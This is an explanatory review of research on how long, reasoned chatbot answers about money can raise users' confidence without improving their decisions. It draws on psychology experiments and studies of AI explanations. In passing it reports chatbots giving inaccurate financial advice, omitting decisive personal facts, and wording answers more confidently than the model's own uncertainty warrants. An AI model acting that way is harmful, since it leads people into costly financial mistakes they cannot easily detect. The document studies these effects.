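# The illusion of clarity in AI financial advice: how long, justified dialogues can raise confidence in wrong decisions

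## What the claim says, and how confidence and accuracy are measured

AI financial advice is guidance from chatbots on saving, investing, borrowing, pensions or tax. The answers usually come with reasons, and users can ask follow-up questions for as long as they like. Researchers in psychology, computer science and finance have studied whether the reasons, the length of the conversation and the back-and-forth make people more confident in a decision without improving it. "Illusion of clarity" is a descriptive label for that outcome, not an established technical term. It means that a person feels they understand a recommendation and that it is sound, but can't tell whether it is right.

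An invented example from British pension rules illustrates it. A 58-year-old employee is due a £30,000 bonus and asks a chatbot whether to put all of it into her pension. The chatbot answers yes, because the money goes in before income tax and the annual allowance, the most she can save in pensions in a tax year before tax is due, is £60,000. She asks whether the £4,000 her employer already pays in counts towards the limit. The chatbot replies that it does, but that the total of £34,000 is still far below £60,000. She asks whether to do it before 5 April, and the chatbot answers yes, if she wants to use this year's allowance. The limits and dates all match the British government's guidance page, *Tax on your private pension contributions*, and by now she feels sure.

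The chatbot never asked whether she had already taken money out of a pension. Two years earlier, she had drawn £12,000 of taxable cash from an old one to pay for a new roof. After such a withdrawal, the allowance drops to £10,000, including employer contributions, according to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax rules to the public. The pension provider M&G gives the same figure for 2026/27 and adds that taking only tax-free cash does not trigger the lower limit. So she has room for £6,000 more this year, and £24,000 of the planned total would be over the limit and liable to tax. Providers tell customers when they trigger the lower limit, so she probably got a letter about it, but nothing in the conversation reminded her of it. Every general rule in the chatbot's answers was correct. Her follow-up questions brought in more correct information and made her more confident,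 but they never brought up the earlier withdrawal.

### Which tools the claim concerns

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on any subject, and usually have only the financial details that the user types in or uploads. Banks have also begun to add their own assistants to their apps. EMARKETER's *Starling Bank launches a Gemini-powered virtual assistant* reported that Starling's assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini, answers customers' questions and sets up budgets and savings goals. Lloyds's assistant can also refer customers to a human expert, according to *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant* (Jones, 2025).

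The illusion of clarity concerns general chatbots and banks' assistants, not robo-advisers. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a robo-adviser as a program that collects a customer's goals, income, assets and risk tolerance, usually through an online questionnaire, and then creates and manages a portfolio. There is little dialogue to persuade the customer, and every customer is at least asked the questions on the questionnaire.

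Users also have less protection when bad advice comes from a general chatbot. In *The Mills Review*, a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) warned that general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight, whereas banks stay accountable under existing rules when they use AI. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 British consumers, only 40% knew they would have no formal recourse after acting on a general chatbot's advice.

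### Four links that researchers can test separately

The claim that long, justified dialogues raise confidence in wrong decisions is really a chain of four claims:

1. Reasons and length raise *felt understanding*, a person's own sense of having understood.
2. Felt understanding raises *confidence*, how likely the person thinks it is that the answer or decision is right.
3. Accuracy does not rise along with confidence.
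4. The person then acts on the wrong advice.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A good explanation of a fund includes its risks, so a saver may understand the fund better and feel less sure about buying it. Longer answers may be more accurate, in which case the extra confidence is justified. A saver may also feel certain and still ring the pension provider before moving any money. Most people in the FCA's survey who had used AI to choose a financial product compared its advice with other sources.

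Length could also raise confidence without making people feel they understand the advice better, if they take a long answer as a sign of care or expertise. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that people without expertise may be especially susceptible to surface features of this kind. The saver would be just as overconfident, but would need a different remedy. Having her explain the advice back might expose a false sense of understanding, but it would help less if she never thought she understood the advice and was merely impressed by it.

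The links also require different evidence. To study felt understanding, researchers ask people how well they think they understood and then test them, since felt and actual understanding can differ. To study the link between confidence and accuracy, they need questions with a known right answer. To find out whether people act on bad advice, they have to observe people making choices, preferably with money at stake.

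### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually measure confidence by asking for a percentage. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a chatbot's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. In other studies, participants say how sure they are of their own final decision. The two measures can differ. The pension saver might be 95% sure that the chatbot's figures are right but only 70% sure that she should put the bonus in her pension, because she might need the cash.

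A confidence rating can be judged only by comparing it with the facts. Psychologists distinguish two ways of making that comparison.

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a well-calibrated person as someone who is right about 70% of the time when reporting 70% confidence across a set of judgments. Calibration therefore can't be measured from a single judgment. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave each participant 40 questions to make this kind of comparison. Most savers face a big pension decision only a handful of times in their lives, which is far too few to learn how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

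*Discrimination* is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. (Psychologists also call it metacognitive sensitivity. It has nothing to do with unfair treatment.)

Some invented numbers show how the two differ. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. People who read short answers report an average confidence of 80%, so they are overconfident by 10 points. People who read long answers with the same recommendations report 90%, and their overconfidence is 20 points. Calibration has plainly got worse. But the overall average hides how confident people were when the advice was right and when it was wrong, and several patterns fit the same 90%:

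| | Average confidence | When advice is right (70 cases) | When advice is wrong (30 cases) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80% | 83% | 73% | 10 points |
| Long answers, same gap | 90% | 93% | 83% | 20 points |
| Long answers, no gap | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20 points |
| Long answers, wider gap | 90% | 96% | 76% | 20 points |

If the gap between confidence in good and bad advice stays at 10 points, the long answers have raised both equally. If it vanishes, readers can no longer tell good advice from bad. If it widens to 20 points, the long answers have helped readers tell them apart, even though readers are more overconfident on average.

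When people act on advice, the same average overconfidence of 20 points can lead to 30 mistakes or to none. Suppose that a saver follows any recommendation in which she has at least 80% confidence and, for simplicity, that her confidence always equals the average for its column. After short answers, she follows the 70 right recommendations and ignores the 30 wrong ones. After long answers with the same gap, her confidence reaches 80% for all 100, so she follows the 30 wrong ones too, although her ability to tell right from wrong recommendations has not changed. With the wider gap, she again follows only the 70 right ones.

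Poor calibration is also usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone who knows that her confidence is 20 points too high on average can subtract 20. If her ratings were 93% and 83%, they become 73% and 63%, and the difference can still help her choose. If both were 90%, they become 70%, which is correct on average but doesn't help her choose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the same point about AI models, noting that developers can often correct calibration afterwards with a statistical adjustment, while better discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

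Real ratings scatter around their averages, so published studies use more careful measures. For calibration a common one is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the ratings into bands, say 60–70% and 70–80%, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, ignores whether it is plus or minus, and averages the differences with more weight on fuller bands:

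ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of ratings in band b and N is the total. Ignoring the sign of each band's gap prevents overconfidence in one band from cancelling out underconfidence in another. Suppose people are 90% confident in half of the recommendations and 50% confident in the other half, and 70% of each half are right. Their average confidence is 70%, which matches the overall accuracy, but their confidence is off by 20 points in each half, so the ECE is 20 points.

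Discrimination is usually measured by the "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the extreme example of someone who reports 100% confidence whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. This person has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration, so a study that reports only one of these measures doesn't tell readers how people did on the other.

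### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Trust* is an attitude towards the adviser, which researchers measure with questionnaires. *Reliance* is acting on the advice, which they measure by looking at what people choose. People often rely more on advisers they trust more, but they can rely on one they do not much trust, for instance because they cannot afford another. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

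People's trust in AI tools depends on what they are trusting the tools to do. In the FCA's survey, 57% of consumers trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information. This is some evidence against a crude version of the claim, since many people evidently do distinguish a clear answer from a correct one when a survey asks them to. A survey of attitudes cannot show whether they still do so when reading a persuasive answer about their own pension.

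*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice, then decided again. If someone first picks the wrong fund, the chatbot recommends the same fund, and they stick with it, an older scoring method counts this as over-reliance because the final choice follows wrong advice. A newer method excludes this case because the advice didn't change the choice. It instead counts how many people who started with the right choice kept it after seeing wrong advice.

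The newer method is better suited to studying the illusion of clarity because it isolates decisions that the advice made worse. But it doesn't cover the many savers who come to a chatbot with no decision in mind. For them, the only fair comparison is with a similar group that got a shorter answer or no answer.

A financial study can measure several of these things carefully without measuring over-reliance. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to rate advice on invented money problems. Participants said separately whether they would trust the advice and whether they would feel comfortable following it. The second answer is only an intention, because participants did not move any money. The researchers also deliberately kept the recommendation for each problem the same while varying its style. This design suits a study of what makes advice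 appealing, but it cannot show whether people follow bad advice more readily than good advice.

Tests of the chatbots have the opposite limit. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported a test by the financial technology firm Saturn. The 57% figure measures how often the answers were inaccurate, but not whether anyone would have believed them.

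### Why financial errors are hard to notice

People often don't find out when a chatbot has misled them about money, so they miss the feedback that tends to correct overconfidence. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain calls financial advice a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after buying it, like a mechanic's diagnosis.

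One reason is that the right answer depends on personal facts. Jain imagines a retired woman of 63 who asks a chatbot when to claim her US state pension. The chatbot may leave out that her husband is younger and in poor health, which can reverse the calculation. The British saver with the bonus had the same problem. The rule that affected her is public, and anyone who knows it applies can look it up in a minute. Kapadia and colleagues call a decision "verifiable" when the advice can be checked against an established financial principle. The saver's decision was verifiable, but she had no reason to check the advice.

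Results also come late. A tax mistake may not surface until an audit, as Jain notes, and some investment mistakes never appear on an account statement, because statements don't list money that a portfolio failed to earn. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), someone who invests £100,000 on the advice of a general-purpose AI tool could end up as much as £42,000 worse off after 20 years, because most of the models recommended overly cautious portfolios.

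Luck also makes it hard to judge financial advice by its results. Suppose a chatbot steers someone into a portfolio that will trail a better one by an average of 1 percentage point a year, but the difference between the two swings by about 10 points from year to year. By the usual statistical standard (a shortfall twice as large as its standard error), it would take about 400 years of results to show that the choice was bad. Meanwhile, the investor will have plenty of good years and may well credit the chatbot for them.

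Investors' own reports are therefore an unreliable measure of how much harm the advice does. Jain argues that surveys probably undercount losses from AI advice because they capture only the losses people noticed. Surveys can also overcount, because some people will blame a chatbot for sound advice that happened to turn out badly.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a *dominated choice*, an option that leaves the chooser worse off than another option in every possible outcome. Suppose two funds track the same share index, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 1%. If the index rises 8%, £10,000 grows to roughly £10,790 in the cheaper fund and £10,700 in the more expensive one. The owner of the more expensive fund sees a £700 gain and has no obvious reason to complain. But an experimenter who offers both funds knows which choice is wrong before the market moves.

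## Psychology before chatbots: why explanation and discussion make people feel sure

Psychologists were studying unjustified confidence decades before people could ask chatbots for financial advice. Their experiments used zips, trivia questions, a case history and football results, and few of them involved much money. They are still useful because they separate things that happen together in a chatbot conversation: feeling that one understands, hearing or inventing reasons, getting more information and talking a decision over.

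### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and rated their original understanding again. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, giving a new rating after each.

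Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that the ratings dropped strongly and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. In two of the original studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, according to a calculation cited by Gaviria and Corredor (2024) in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

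The illusion is larger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. People judge fairly well whether they know a country's capital, how to cook pasta or the plot of a film. One likely reason is that a fact is easy to test, because the name of the capital either comes to mind or doesn't. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete. The saver with the £30,000 bonus could quickly check whether she remembered the £60,000 allowance, but not whether she understood why paying in the whole bonus was safe.

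Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability, not a feeling. Someone who understands something can work out what would happen if circumstances were different, and the more of these what-if questions they can answer, the deeper their understanding. By this standard, a good way to test the saver would be to ask her what would change if she earned less, or if she had already taken cash from another pension. She could fail that test and still feel that the advice made perfect sense.

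Keil suggested several causes of the illusion, some of which fit chatbots well. People mistake information they can see for information they remember, which could easily happen with a reply that is still on the screen. Someone who learns what a car's brakes do may also feel that they know how brakes work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people replace the hard question of how a device's parts produce its behaviour with the easier one of how to operate it. Similarly, a saver who has learned how to make a pension contribution may feel that she understands pension tax.

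However, the drop in ratings is an imprecise measure of hidden gaps. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and then re-rate all six. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained. People often give lower ratings when asked a second time, so in two further experiments the researchers added a comparison group that copied out a text instead of explaining. Explaining still lowered ratings, even of unrelated subjects. After trying to explain a zip, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Struggling with one explanation seems to make people humbler in general. If the saver became less sure of her pension plan after trying to explain it, that alone would not show that she had misunderstood it.

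Psychologists do not agree on what causes the illusion either. Gaviria and Corredor found that people overrate their knowledge more on subjects they feel they ought to know about, such as inflation. In a later study with 255 students and a set of historical events, the two researchers did not find this effect.

This research also doesn't directly support the claim about chatbots. Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first, inflated ratings before they had read any explanation, so their overconfidence came from everyday familiarity rather than an adviser's fluent answer. Other work is more relevant. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues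 (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Adding irrelevant sentences about the brain made the explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

Looking things up can have a similar effect. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found that people who had just searched for answers online rated their own ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

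### Fluency and the signal to stop thinking

*Fluency* is the ease with which people read a text or process an idea, and it affects what they believe. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, which is chance level, and the easy ones more often. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) found that repetition also makes statements seem truer. A long conversation with a chatbot combines easy-to-read text with a repeated recommendation.

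Relying on fluency can be reasonable. People generally come across true statements more often than false ones, so a familiar statement deserves some extra trust. People can also learn to interpret fluency differently. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements in which the easy-to-process ones tended to be false, and they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

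Harder-to-read text does not necessarily make people think harder. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer et al., 2015) found that a hard-to-read font had no effect on how many trick maths problems people solved. The paper pooled 16 replication attempts with the well-known original experiment, in which people had solved more problems in the harder font.

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, gives a philosophical account of why the feeling of clarity could be dangerous. People don't have time to get to the bottom of every question, so they need some signal that they have thought enough. They use the feeling of clarity as that signal, and keep thinking while they feel confused. But the feeling only tends to accompany understanding, and can be produced without it. Real understanding lets people sort things into categories, see connections and generate explanations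 easily. A conspiracy theory imitates this by offering a simple explanation for every event, and its promoters have an advantage over honest explainers because they don't have to be accurate.

This can happen without anyone intending harm. Nguyen's other main example is the single score, such as a ranking of countries by quality of life, which officials often create for good administrative reasons. Nguyen compares such systems to an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for anyone trying to eat healthily. A chatbot trained to be clear and helpful could be hostile in the same sense.

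Nguyen offers this as a plausible hypothesis that would tie together findings from several fields, not as an experimental result. Keil had already proposed that people use their sense of understanding in a similar way, as a signal that they know enough. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues for a more direct effect, that the experience of clarity can sometimes compel a person to believe what seems clear.

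If Nguyen is right, the pension saver went wrong when the advice became clear to her, because she then stopped looking for reasons why it might not apply. But the argument doesn't fit long dialogues very well. If she found the first answer perfectly clear, the argument implies she would have stopped there, yet she asked two more questions. Perhaps she felt sure only about the main question, whether to pay in the bonus, and was still curious about the details.

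### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) gave people a patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as running for political office. Explaining the event made people rate it as more likely, even when they knew it was hypothetical.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that to explain something, people must temporarily treat it as true. This assumption shapes how they see the problem, judge the evidence and search for information, so they give less consideration to the alternatives. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, and Tešić and Hahn also describe the effect as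 consistent across studies.

When someone asks a chatbot why a technology fund would be a good choice for her, she has to imagine the fund doing well to follow the answer. She may never imagine it doing badly, because she hasn't asked about that. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on confidence and AI, argues that users often ask chatbots leading questions like this one, which point towards what they already think.

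Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether thinking of reasons against an answer has the opposite effect. In their first experiment, they analysed the answers of 68 volunteers to ten general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, the volunteers chose one of two answers and gave the probability that they were right. They then answered ten more questions, but before choosing they listed every reason they could find for and against both answers. In the second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer first and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

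| What people wrote | Overconfidence without writing | Overconfidence with writing |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Listing all the reasons cut overconfidence by more than two-thirds. Average confidence fell from 72% to 70%, and accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, although the rise in accuracy could have been chance. Writing a single reason against the answer did less. It improved the calibration score by more than chance would explain, but the fall in overconfidence could have been chance. Writing a reason in favour did almost nothing, which the researchers took to mean that people think of those reasons anyway. People found reasons against much harder to produce.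 The researchers excluded 11 people from the group asked for reasons against because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour.

The volunteers' ratings of their own reasons showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Even the full list of reasons did not clearly help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The study's measure of discrimination rose from 0.009 to 0.018, which could be due to chance.

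Koehler's review seems to conflict with the finding that writing a supporting reason makes no difference. The results may differ because Koriat's volunteers had already chosen an answer, and had probably justified it to themselves before anyone asked them to. In the experiments on explaining outcomes, people had to explain something a researcher had picked. If so, a chatbot's reasons should raise confidence most among savers who arrive undecided, or who favour an option but can't say why.

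### More information raises confidence faster than accuracy

Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 people the case history of a man called Joseph Kidd in four instalments. Eight were clinical psychologists and the others were students. After each instalment, everyone answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, and said how confident they were. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

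| Material read so far | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brief background | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Plus childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Plus school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Plus army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

The judges' confidence rose by about 20 percentage points, but their accuracy rose by less than 2. By the end, they expected to be right more than half the time but were right just over a quarter of the time. They also changed fewer answers at each stage, so the later material seems mostly to have reassured them about choices they had already made. However, the study covered only one case, and because accuracy was never far above guessing, the questions may have been too hard for anything in the file to help.

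A later study, *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008), had people predict the results of American college football games, where there is no dispute about the right answer. As they received more statistics, their confidence again rose more than their accuracy. The researchers concluded that people do not allow for their own limited ability to use extra information. Someone with 30 statistics has more information than someone with six and feels better informed, but can't combine 30 numbers in their head.

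Extra information can also make judgements worse. In *The Illusion of Knowledge* (2007), Hall, Ariss and Todorov had people predict basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score. Half also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made them more confident and less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and more on what they thought they knew about the teams. An investor comparing two index funds by their charges could go wrong in the same way if a chatbot added that the more expensive one came from a famous company.

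Information helps when it bears on the question, as *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* also argues, so none of this means that people are better off knowing less. One fact about withdrawals would have helped the pension saver more than the answers to both of her follow-up questions.

### Talking a decision over

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality*, studied people who discussed a decision with others and then made the final choice alone. For sports predictions, discussion made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, calibration or discrimination.

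Heath and Gonzalez concluded that discussion raises confidence mainly because people have to explain their choices to others. They build a rationale as they talk, and convince themselves. If the extra confidence came from learning things from one another, people should change their minds, or at least become less sure, when others disagree. The researchers found little sign of this in dilemmas about how much risk to take. Even people whose partners unanimously disagreed with them often changed neither their choice nor their confidence.

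Their last study tested this idea by removing the conversation. People who built a case for their position on their own also became more confident. Heath and Gonzalez called the test preliminary, and its result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Koriat and colleagues that writing one reason for an answer has no effect. Perhaps building a whole case has an effect that writing a single reason doesn't, or perhaps people persuade themselves more easily about a dilemma than about a trivia question.

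In most chatbot conversations, the user asks questions and the chatbot explains. Heath and Gonzalez's account therefore applies best to users who argue back or explain at length why they want to do something. For a user who only reads, any extra confidence would have to come from something else, such as the fluency of the text or the effort of imagining that the advice is right.

### Investors who moved online

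The closest financial precedent is the move to online trading in the 1990s. Barber and Odean (2002), in *Online Investors*, followed 1,607 investors who switched from trading by phone to trading online. Before the switch, these investors had beaten the market by more than 2 percentage points a year. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and trailed the market by more than 3 points a year.

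Barber and Odean attributed the change to overconfidence rather than to cheaper and faster trading. The investors had just done well and probably gave themselves the credit. Going online then gave them a lot of data and direct control over their trades, and both can make people feel more capable than they are.

Barber and Odean inferred this overconfidence from behaviour and did not ask the investors how sure they were. Some of the fall in returns was also to be expected, because people who switch after unusually good years tend to do less well afterwards whatever they do, but that can't explain why they traded more. A bigger difficulty in applying the result to chatbots is that these investors got data and convenience, not advice. A chatbot that advised them to trade less might have left them better off.

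### Where the effects fail and where explaining helps

Explaining things to oneself is one of the better ways to learn. Chi and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, had schoolchildren read a text about the circulation of the blood. One group explained each sentence to themselves, and the other read the text twice. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among the children who explained and 22 among those who reread, so the children who explained did understand more. Explaining can therefore help people understand a correct text, though it can also make an unproven outcome seem more likely. Whether it helps or harms depends partly on whether what they are explaining is true.

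Discussion also helps when people can recognise the right answer once someone points it out. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle in which they had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. When students worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups. A member who saw the answer could show the others why it was right. No one can show in advance who will win a football game, which may be why Heath and Gonzalez found no such benefit. Financial questions come in both kinds. A saver can use a calculator to confirm which of two otherwise identical funds is the better buy, but discussion can't establish whether shares will rise next year.

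The link between people's sense of understanding and the firmness of their opinions has also proved weaker than it once looked. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked Americans to explain how policies such as a higher retirement age would work. Afterwards, people said they understood the policies less well and took more moderate positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people. Participants again felt they understood the policies less well, but their positions did not become more moderate. An extreme position is not quite the same as a confident one, but the result suggests that a saver could discover that she doesn't understand a recommendation and remain just as keen to follow it.

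Some people are more prone to the illusion of explanatory depth than others. Gaviria and Corredor cite evidence that people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, show less of it about consumer products. They also cite a finding that graduates overestimate their ability to explain subjects in the field they studied, but not everyday subjects. So an economics graduate asking about bonds may be more at risk than her ease with the vocabulary suggests.

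### What the mechanisms predict about chatbots

These mechanisms would not all have the same effects, so experiments with chatbots can help tell them apart. If the illusion of explanatory depth extends to explanations that people receive, reading a chatbot's reasons should raise a saver's rating of her own understanding more than her test score. The difference should be largest on "what if" questions and smallest on plain facts such as the size of an allowance.

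If Nguyen is right, clearer answers will lead people to ask fewer questions and check fewer sources, which would make clear advice risky even in a short conversation. Oskamp's result suggests a risk in long conversations, where each additional reply should make the user a little more confident, even if it adds nothing relevant to the decision. A researcher could test these two ideas separately by independently varying the clarity of the first answer and the number of later ones.

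If explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, whether the reasons are for or against it should matter more than how many there are. Three reasons for buying a fund should raise confidence, while two reasons for and one against might not. The results from Koriat and colleagues suggest some caution about this, because people who wrote one reason for and one against hardly changed. Many of their reasons against were minor qualifications of the reason in favour. A chatbot that recommends a fund and adds that "all investments carry risk" may be giving a similarly weak reason against it.

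Heath and Gonzalez suggest that people become confident by building a rationale as they talk. If so, a user who has to defend a plan against a sceptical chatbot could become more attached to it. Information-based accounts predict that the user would become less attached, at least when the chatbot's objections are good.

A chatbot can often correctly answer a question about tax or fees, which is a large advantage over the sources in the older experiments. Oskamp's judges had only a thin file, and the people who discussed football with Heath and Gonzalez's participants did not know who would win. When the chatbot's answer is correct, a user who becomes 20 points more confident after reading its explanation may have been underconfident before.

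## Controlled experiments on the length and content of AI explanations

Experimenters who show people a single AI answer can control features that vary freely in a real conversation, such as the answer's length, the reasons it gives and whether it is correct. Most of these experiments use exam questions, trivia or fact-checking, not financial advice.

### Longer answers make readers surer

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a chatbot's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and researchers can read these probabilities from some models. If a model gives option C in a multiple-choice question a probability of 46%, its confidence in C is 46%. Trivia questions had no list of options, so the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".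 Readers did not see these probabilities and had to judge from the chatbot's words how likely an answer was to be right.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered the exam questions, and GPT-4o answered the trivia questions. Current models answer far more of these questions correctly than these three older ones, so the results are better evidence about readers than about current chatbots.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. So the explanations gave readers little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong. People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging answers about it.

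Readers also overestimated how often the models got the exam questions right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the model's confidence was low, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and PaLM2 50%. Readers used to a chatbot that is usually right would have started out too confident.

That can't explain the effect of length, which the researchers tested on 179 other people. Each answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none, which made nine versions. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had between 24 and 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words.

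Confidence rose with each step in length. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference and no difference, was over 100 for the step from no explanation to a short one and 25 for the step from short to long. Anything above 10 counts as strong evidence of a difference. But readers got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.57 without an explanation and 0.54 with a long one, and the data fit no difference better. This resembles the "same gap" row in the earlier table of invented numbers, where longer answers raise confidence in good and bad advice alike.

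However, the long explanations also contained more reasons. The researchers produced the short ones by telling the model to use as few words as possible, which cuts arguments along with padding. Short explanations could also be misleading. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", but one of its short explanations included the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions (momentum is). A reader who knew no physics would probably not have noticed the error.

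### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in ones that began "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident in answers that expressed certainty. The default explanations, however, didn't convey the model's uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

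The researchers then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as those for an "I am not sure" answer when the model's probability was low. In this subset, readers' confidence was much closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

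Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them knew too little to answer without the chatbot. Across the exam experiments, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the chatbot had been right in 39%. A warning that an answer is doubtful might be more useful to the pension saver, because she could ring her provider, whereas someone taking a quiz can only guess at a better answer.

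### Explanations compared with bare answers and sources

An early experiment with ChatGPT showed both a benefit and a risk of AI explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether difficult claims were true. People were right 59% of the time on their own and 74% of the time with an explanation from GPT-3.5. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages instead did about as well (73%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who read the explanations.

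The average combined very different results for right and wrong explanations. People were right 87% of the time when the explanation reached the right verdict, but only 35% of the time when it reached the wrong one, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for those with the passages. People without help saw neither the AI's reasons nor its verdict, so the experiment can't separate the harm caused by each. Each group also had only 16 people.

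People were less confident after reading a short, one-paragraph explanation than after reading the ten passages, which ran to almost 1,900 words. This was true whether their own judgments were right or wrong. The result seems to count against the claim, but the people who read more were more confident and no more accurate overall, much like Oskamp's judges as their case file grew.

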